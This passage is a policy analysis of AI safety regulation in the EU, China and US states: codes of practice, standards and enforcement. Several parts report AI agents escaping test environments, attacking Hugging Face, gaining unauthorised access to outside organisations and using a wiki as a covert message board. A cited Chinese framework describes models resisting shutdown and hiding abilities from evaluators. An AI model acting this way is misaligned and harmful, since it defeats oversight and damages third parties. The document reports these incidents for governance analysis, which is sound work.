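Some of the chairs had already studied company safety frameworks. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, was the lead author of the 2025 comparison between those frameworks and international standards. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on governance. The safety chapter has the same basic structure as the company frameworks. This made it easier for companies to accept, since several already claimed to work this way.

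### What changed between the drafts

The code's first draft named six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the compulsory list had only four. Automated AI research no longer had its own entry, and discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional.

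The final code keeps the four compulsory risks but partly addresses the protest by requiring signatories to look for other systemic risks and to consider fundamental rights when they do. A company may still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but only after doing the analysis. The Act gives some support for the shorter list, because it defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a powerful one.

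The final code kept the requirement for outside testing but narrowed it. The third draft required a company to obtain an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks, including tests of the model, before releasing it, unless the company could show that the model was safe enough. The final code requires independent tests of the model but not an independent assessment of the overall risk. A company does not need independent tests if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the full process, or if the company has searched early enough and still cannot find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

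Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since qualified evaluators are scarce and a minor update may not need a full examination. But the company is the first to judge whether an exception applies. The code is still stricter on this point than most international risk-management standards.

### Complaints about lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the largest AI companies had better access to the drafting than anyone else. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants submitted written comments and voted online for the questions they wanted answered.

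The Act itself gives the two groups different roles. It allows the AI Office to invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, and says that civil society, academics and others may "support the process". The Commission stresses the experts' independence and the large number of participants. The number is weak evidence of balance, because a thousand people can comment on a draft without influencing it much. The changes between drafts are better evidence, but they are mixed, since the narrower list suited the companies and the renewed attention to fundamental rights answered their critics.

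*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the American government, by contrast, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code.

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, the Commission named 26 companies as the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI (Kroet, 2025). A year later, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The large developers had stayed, and the companies no longer listed included small firms such as Accexible.

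Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. No major Chinese developer has signed, although Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download.

xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two, so the refusals do not fit neatly with the idea that companies resist the most expensive safety clauses. Copyright rules affect the data a company uses to train every model, while the safety chapter largely formalises work that its competitors had already promised to do.

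### What a signature does in law

All providers of general-purpose models must obey the Act, whether or not they sign the code. Signing changes how they show compliance. The Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It must also take into account a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

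A company that does not sign the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

The code therefore works much like recognised good practice in Britain, in that a company may use another method but has to justify it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler found the same expectation in the AI Office's first formal questions, namely that a provider should have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU and has dealt with the office directly.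 If the office generally reads the law this way, Meta still has to match the code's substance, even though it avoided making a public commitment.

The AI Office also influences how the code is interpreted after companies sign it. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, which in July 2026 discussed clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an unsafe model. OpenAI's framework contains such a clause. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office said companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence and procedures. Under the code, a regulator can therefore question a decision that OpenAI's framework leaves to the company.

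Other parts of the code need similar interpretation. Signatories promise to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) studies this commitment, drawing on practices from other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The checklist makes the commitment more precise without another round of negotiation, but it is not binding.

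### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out:

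| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model, or have someone else test it, and demand access for this purpose |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company may offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable against one company without a change in the law or the code.

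The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. They also had to describe the access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored the use of their models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

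These requests followed two serious incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

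The incidents expose a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escapes, since both models were being tested. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such a test. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the code, which commits them to assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, including its development. They may therefore have promised more than the Act requires, and the Commission might be unable to fine them for breaking those additional commitments.

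The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets specific deadlines. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks by then. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met a deadline or whether the Commission thought one applied.

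On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could recall AI models "in extreme cases". By late November it was still asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

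In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the Commission to go further, using evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare, such as how much computing power they used to train a model. A company that understates this figure could avoid the safety duties. They therefore asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims.

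Three or four months is too short to judge enforcement. But the Commission has already obtained answers that neither METR nor a journalist could demand, and a false answer now carries a penalty.

### The standards for high-risk systems

The AI Act's high-risk systems are those with listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act states these duties broadly, so makers need standards to know what is enough.

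In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations for these standards: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose members are national standards bodies. As at ISO and IEC, many of the experts who write the drafts work for companies. The European Parliament's briefing records how the timetable slipped:

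| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, for delivery by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the new deadline |
| May 2026 | The Council and Parliament adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties |
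| October 2026 | The standards bodies publish the first standard, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed uses apply, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products apply, a year later than planned |

The other standards were still in development in October 2026. The Digital Omnibus gives their absence as one of the reasons for the postponement.

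When dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, Commission spokesperson Regnier replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. The Commission proposed the postponement four months later.

### Whether the delay was avoidable

The original timetable was never realistic. It gave the committee 23 months, and the law the committee was supposed to explain was not final for the first 14 of them. ISO 26262 took about six years from the working group's first meeting to publication, even though it could build on IEC 61508. The second edition of IEC 62304 is still unfinished after most of a decade. By comparison, one AI standard in 41 months is slow but not unusual.

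The committee also had a harder task than the ISO 26262 committee, because its standards have to protect people's rights as well as their safety. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable men and 13% of suitable women. A standard could forbid such a gap or merely require the maker to measure and record it. Engineers can calculate the two percentages, but they have no special expertise in deciding how much unfairness is acceptable.

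The better criticism of the law is that legislators fixed a date for the duties but relied on a private committee to make them workable in time. When the committee was late, companies could reasonably say that they did not know how to comply, and the duties were postponed. This gives any company that dislikes the law a reason to let the drafting drag on. Nobody has shown that companies did so deliberately, and the committee's confidentiality makes this hard to check.

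The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, and these give the same presumption of conformity. The Commission would have needed technical staff to write them, and companies might have found them less practical than a standard. But because the Commission had this option, the committee's delay did not by itself force the EU to postpone the duties.

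In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by letting drafts that passed the enquiry vote be published without a second, formal vote, and by letting small groups of experts finish the most delayed texts. Some experts on the committee objected that this sacrificed the consensus that gives a standard its authority. The code of practice had avoided this problem by never requiring a vote, but it carries less legal weight as a result.

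### Private standards and public law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it difficult to treat harmonised standards as purely private documents. The first concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction built on crushed stone. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The company sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. In October 2016 the court held that the standard was part of EU law, and that the court could therefore interpret it, even though a private body had written it. The court reasoned that the Commission had requested the standard and that its publication in the Official Journal gave it legal effects.

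If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying, but standards bodies earn money by selling copies. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to give two nonprofit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, free access to four standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure but did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright.

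Neither ruling settled who should write the standards or how openly. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), based on public documents and interviews with people involved, argues that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and Google are pushing for weak AI standards while independent experts and civil society are outnumbered and short of money. The group campaigns against corporate influence, so its description of the standards as weak needs checking against the texts. Its complaint about secrecy is easier to confirm. According to the complaint summarised in CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings.

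The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting and says that it is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which every participant must respect. That does not fully meet the objection, because a committee can be open with its own members and still tell the public very little.

Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In April 2026 Anjinho (2026) cited the Public.Resource.Org ruling and asked to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission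 does not have to follow the Ombudsman's advice, but most of the AI standards are still drafts, so greater openness could affect what they require.

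## 2023 to 2026: Chinese technical documents and mandatory standards

TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the state-run Standardization Administration of China, published its final safety requirements for chatbots in February 2024, less than five months after the first public draft. Firms had to assess themselves against these requirements when they registered a service. In Europe, by contrast, legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because a private committee was late with the standards. TC260's guidance on the most severe risks has had much less force than its chatbot requirements.

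### Three grades of text

Chinese technical rules for AI come in three grades:

| Grade | Formal status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical document or practice guide | A committee's own text, below the level of a national standard | TC260-003, on the safety of generative AI services (2024) |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Voluntary | GB/T 45654, on the same subject (2025) |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Compulsory | GB 45438, on labelling AI-generated content (2025) |

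GB stands for *guobiao*, or "national standard". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes the authority of mandatory standards as "almost equivalent to law and regulations". These standards can matter more than the law to a company's compliance staff because they give exact instructions.

A text can have more practical force than its formal grade suggests. TC260-003 has the lowest grade of the three examples, but a regulation made it part of the decision on whether a firm could offer a chatbot to the public.

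### The test for registering a chatbot

Article 17 of the 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, requires a security assessment. TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), set the standard for that assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Under TC260-003, a firm that registers a service must assess it against every provision and submit a report to the authorities. The firm may do the assessment itself or hire someone else. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report.

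The document lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate medical information. One test covers training data. The firm has people check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. It also checks at least 10% of all its data with software and other techniques, and at least 98% of the data checked this way must pass.

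Another test covers refusals. The firm writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse, then draws at least 300 at random from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

The second half stops a firm from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions in this half must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the model has to answer questions about politics without producing anything on the prohibited list.

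A sample of 300 is fairly small. Suppose a firm has written 10,000 questions that its model should refuse, and the model refuses 93% of them. In a sample of 300, it would refuse 279 on average, six short of the 285 needed to pass, but it would pass by luck about one time in ten. If the firm drew five separate samples, the chance of passing at least once would be about 40%, and TC260-003 does not limit the number of attempts. A bigger weakness is that the firm writes the questions itself, because easy questions would let a poor model pass every time.

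Failing a provision does not automatically end the application. A firm may use a different safeguard if it explains the substitute in detail and proves that it works equally well. A firm that has tried and failed to meet a provision must describe its plan for meeting it later. The difference between "shall" and "should" matters, as it does under OSHA's policy for American chemical plants, because missing a "should" does not affect the overall result.

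### From technical document to national standard

TC260 published a draft national standard based on the document in May 2024. The government issued the final version, GB/T 45654, in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Its introduction states that it supports registration, testing and evaluation, so although it is voluntary in form, it has the same practical role as TC260-003. The promotion to a higher grade came with several weaker requirements, as a comparison with SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) shows:

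| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654 (2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled answers free of the listed risks | At least 90% | At least 90%, still in the main text | Unchanged |
| Pass marks for training data and refusals | Requirements in the main text | Reference methods in an appendix | Looser in form |
| Rules for staff who label safety data | Shall cover all 31 risks | Should cover all 31 risks | Looser |
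| Users who repeatedly enter illegal content | Firm acts after three times in a row or five in a day | Firm chooses the number | Looser |
| Another firm's foundation model | Must already be registered | No such clause | Dropped |
| AI that deceives people or copies itself, and help with malware or biological and chemical weapons | Firms shall pay attention to these risks | No such clause | Dropped |
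| Hidden backdoors in a model | Not mentioned | Firms shall inspect for them regularly | Tighter |
| Models that run on a user's own device | Not mentioned | Safety logs and updates required | Tighter |

Some of this dilution may have little practical effect. If officials still expect 96% and 95% when a firm registers, moving the numbers to an appendix makes little difference to the firm. Officials could also use the registration process to keep requiring registered foundation models. The clause on deception and weapons had never included a test, so a firm could satisfy it without doing much. But it was the only provision in the registration document about the dangers that Western companies' safety frameworks focus on.

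Courts could give the standard further weight, though so far this is only a possibility. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. A judge deciding whether a provider was careless could reasonably look at GB/T 45654, much as German lawyers treat ISO 26262 as the state of the art for cars.

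### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling also began with voluntary guidance. In 2023 TC260 issued a practice guide on identifying AI-generated content. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists the guide as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released the mandatory standard GB 45438 on 14 March 2025 together with a regulation, the Labelling Measures, and both took effect on 1 September, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025).

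The standard specifies how those covered by the regulation must label content. Label text on a picture or video must be at least 5% as high as the shortest side, or 54 pixels on a video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Video labels must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Files also need a hidden metadata label that identifies the service that made them and gives each a unique number. Digital watermarks are optional.

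Labelling was easier to make compulsory than the safety of a whole chatbot, for several reasons. Earlier regulations already required labels, so the standard only had to supply the details. An inspector can measure letters on a screen, whereas judging whether an answer "harms the national image" takes interpretation. Labelling also costs less than filtering billions of items of training data. Linklaters' *China* reported in the week the rules took effect that Tencent, Douyin, Weibo and DeepSeek, among others, had already responded.

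### Guidance on severe risks

TC260 deals with severe risks mainly in a separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it has revised every year since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could outrun human control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The breakout closely resembles the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face that summer. The framework calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

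华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces an interview in which Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick for judging companies. This would resemble the role of recognised good practice in Britain, except that China still has no general AI law to back a regulator's demands.

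Chinese companies have published little safety policy of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the Seoul commitments to publish one. None of the twelve policies that METR counted in December 2025 came from a Chinese company. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also helped to draft TC260-003, published a voluntary framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. A company may test for dangerous abilities without publishing a policy, but outsiders then have no promise to hold it to.

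On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports the statement and notes that the justice minister had promised faster work on AI legislation earlier in the year. The planning agency had made a similar promise in July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. These are statements of intent and create no duties. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that Wang also mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world in 2026, which may be adding some urgency, and called on countries to develop safety standards together.

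Even a strict registration test would miss some of these dangers. TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research. It is less clear how they apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights for download, as many Chinese companies do.

### Registration or state control

Chinese guidance may become binding quickly because firms need to register, or because the state controls the committees that write it. TC260, for example, belongs to a government agency. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from two CAC institutes. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped draft TC260-003. Such a committee does not need votes from dozens of countries, and it can write a text to fit a regulation that the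 same government has just issued.

Companies made up 17 of the 35 organisations that drafted TC260-003, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek joined for the national standard. Chinese firms therefore helped write the requirements they would have to meet, as carmakers had with MISRA's guidelines. That may explain why some requirements became looser, though no public record shows who proposed each change. TC260-003 and the national standard also share some individual drafters. Yao Xiangzhen is first on both lists, and Hao Chunliang is near the top of both.

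Registration, rather than state control, seems to give TC260's documents their force. The state controls the committee that wrote both documents, yet TC260-003 affected firms almost at once, while the governance framework is still optional after three editions. The main difference is that officials ask for an assessment against TC260-003 when a firm registers. State control seems mainly to explain how fast the committee can write a document. In the United States, firms similarly follow IEC 62304 to get medical devices approved, although the FDA does not control the IEC.

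The comparison is imperfect because the two Chinese documents also differ in subject. The refusal test covers political content and discrimination but not weapons. The government evidently cared enough about political content to set pass marks for it, and it could add tests for weapons or loss of control to registration without a new law. Perhaps it has not done so because it is reluctant to slow its companies down or does not know what to test. The existing pass marks would be too low for such tests. A chatbot can meet the 90% requirement even if one answer in ten contains a listed risk, which may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate remarks but not for instructions for making a nerve agent.

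### What outsiders can check

Labels are the easiest part to verify. Anyone can measure the label text on an image from a Chinese service or check the file for the hidden label. A researcher can also ask a public chatbot 300 questions and count the refusals, but the result may differ from the firm's because the firm used its own questions.

Only the company and anyone it lets in can draw 4,000 items of training data and check them. TC260-003 requires firms to give their assessment reports to the authorities but not to publish them, so outsiders cannot see which provisions a firm failed or what reasons it gave. The rules themselves can also be hard to obtain. China finalised a companion standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had not found a public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity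 Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

CSET also translated GB/T 45654 and doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A firm that updates its chatbot every few weeks has to repeat its own safety assessment after each important update, so it has an incentive to decide that an update was not important. The number of applications that officials reject and the number of services they re-examine after registration would be better evidence of enforcement than the text of the standard.

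## 2023 to 2026: American state laws, federal pledges and federal bills

Unlike China, the United States doesn't require a company to assess a chatbot's safety and report the results before offering it to the public. Since 2023 the federal government has relied mostly on companies' pledges, but some states have gone further. California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and other states reward companies for using voluntary risk-management standards.

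### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have safety and security measures, and a way to shut the model down completely, before training such a model. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. Developers could have been fined up to 10% of their spending on computing for the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

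*California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against the bill by the technology industry. In August, Wiener took some of the industry's advice and removed a proposed state agency and a penalty for perjury. The amended bill passed the state Senate by 30 to 9, a narrower margin than the original's 32 to 1, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024).

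Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

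Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires much less of developers. That difference matters more than the objection about size, which does not explain his decision because SB 53 also covers only very large models.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

New York followed California in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after negotiating amendments. The table compares both laws with the vetoed bill:

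| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Complete shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No such duty | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | Developers disclose whether they used one | Developers disclose whether they used one |
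| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | No provision |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* sets out its thresholds. A model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

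In the framework, the company must explain how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, the results of risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

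According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes no framework or violates its own. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU could fine the same company at least 15 times as much.

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it. They added a mandatory outside audit in July 2025 and later removed it. Another California Legislature analysis lists further late changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. Some types of incidents now count only if they cause actual harm. Companies also no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, which may be their most capable, and instead give confidential summaries to the state's Office of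 Emergency Services.

Amendments narrowed New York's RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

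### Alleged breaches and the OpenAI lawsuit

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's framework promises special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk, but the group said the company released it without those safeguards.

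According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read it as requiring the extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, under which a company writes the rule it must follow and unclear drafting can help it avoid a penalty.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said OpenAI had not done so for its new Astra models. This claim is easier to check than the first because anyone can see whether a company has published a document.

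California's main action against OpenAI concerns the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued it in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

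The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Under those older laws, the state can ask the court, as it does here, to order OpenAI to change its conduct as well as pay penalties. It also does not have to show that the attack fits SB 53's narrowed list of incidents. Britain's HSE and America's OSHA had likewise used general duties where no specific rule applied.

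Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by assuring it that the company ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. If the court agrees, a company could face legal consequences for breaking its voluntary statements about safety, even if no law requires it to make them. So far, these are only the state's allegations.

### Laws that copy company practice

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that the most demanding state proposals have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. The history of SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely supports this. Both laws kept the safety framework, which the leading developers had already published, but lost the compulsory outside audit. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan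 includes the complete shutdown requirement, one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047.

The evidence suggests that legislators find it easiest to require what leading companies already say they do, but some have gone further. SB 1047, the most demanding bill, passed both houses by wide margins and failed only because the governor vetoed it. By June 2026 Illinois had approved SB 315, which requires outside evaluation despite the opposition that had removed this requirement elsewhere. SB 53 also added fines, deadlines for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers, none of which a company could create for itself in the same form. CSIS compared only six state bills, too few to establish a general rule.

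There is a good case for writing such practice into law. A company can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, as Anthropic did with its unconditional commitment to pause. SB 53 still lets a company weaken its framework, but it requires the company to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The law also applies to large developers that never published the frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit.

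The main objection is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one developer promises outside tests before every release but misses one, while another promises only to "consider" such tests and never runs any. The first could be fined $1 million, although it did far more testing. Anthropic already keeps its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, which California may not be able to enforce.

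A law that copies existing practice also copies its gaps. Few company frameworks state how much risk is acceptable, and SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much risk to accept. A legal minimum for the most important safeguards would reduce the incentive to make vague promises, but legislators would have to agree on technical requirements that are still changing quickly.

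### State safe harbours

Several states have taken a less conspicuous route and referred to voluntary standards in their laws. The two best known are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both describe how to find, measure and manage risks, and neither sets a maximum level of risk. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, compares how states use them. A deployer is a company that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system:

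| State law | What it does with outside standards |
|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Deployers must align their risk management with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar standard; following one also gives developers and deployers a legal defence |
| Texas's AI law (2025) | Nobody has to follow a standard, but doing so gives developers and deployers a defence |
| Montana's SB 212 | Deployers in critical infrastructure must consider outside standards in their risk management |
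| California's SB 53 | Large developers must disclose how far they use national and international standards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must disclose how they handle such standards |

Colorado went furthest, because it both required and rewarded alignment with outside standards. The state replaced its Act in 2026, after a working group had proposed a revision that removed every mention of them. A standard named in a statute can therefore lose its legal force even if the standard itself doesn't change.

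Bills in other states would extend the idea. One in Washington would presume that a company complies with the law if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, much as the EU does with harmonised standards. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from some product-liability claims if they tested their systems in line with industry practice and gave the attorney general a data sheet on the system's training data, foreseeable risks and test results.

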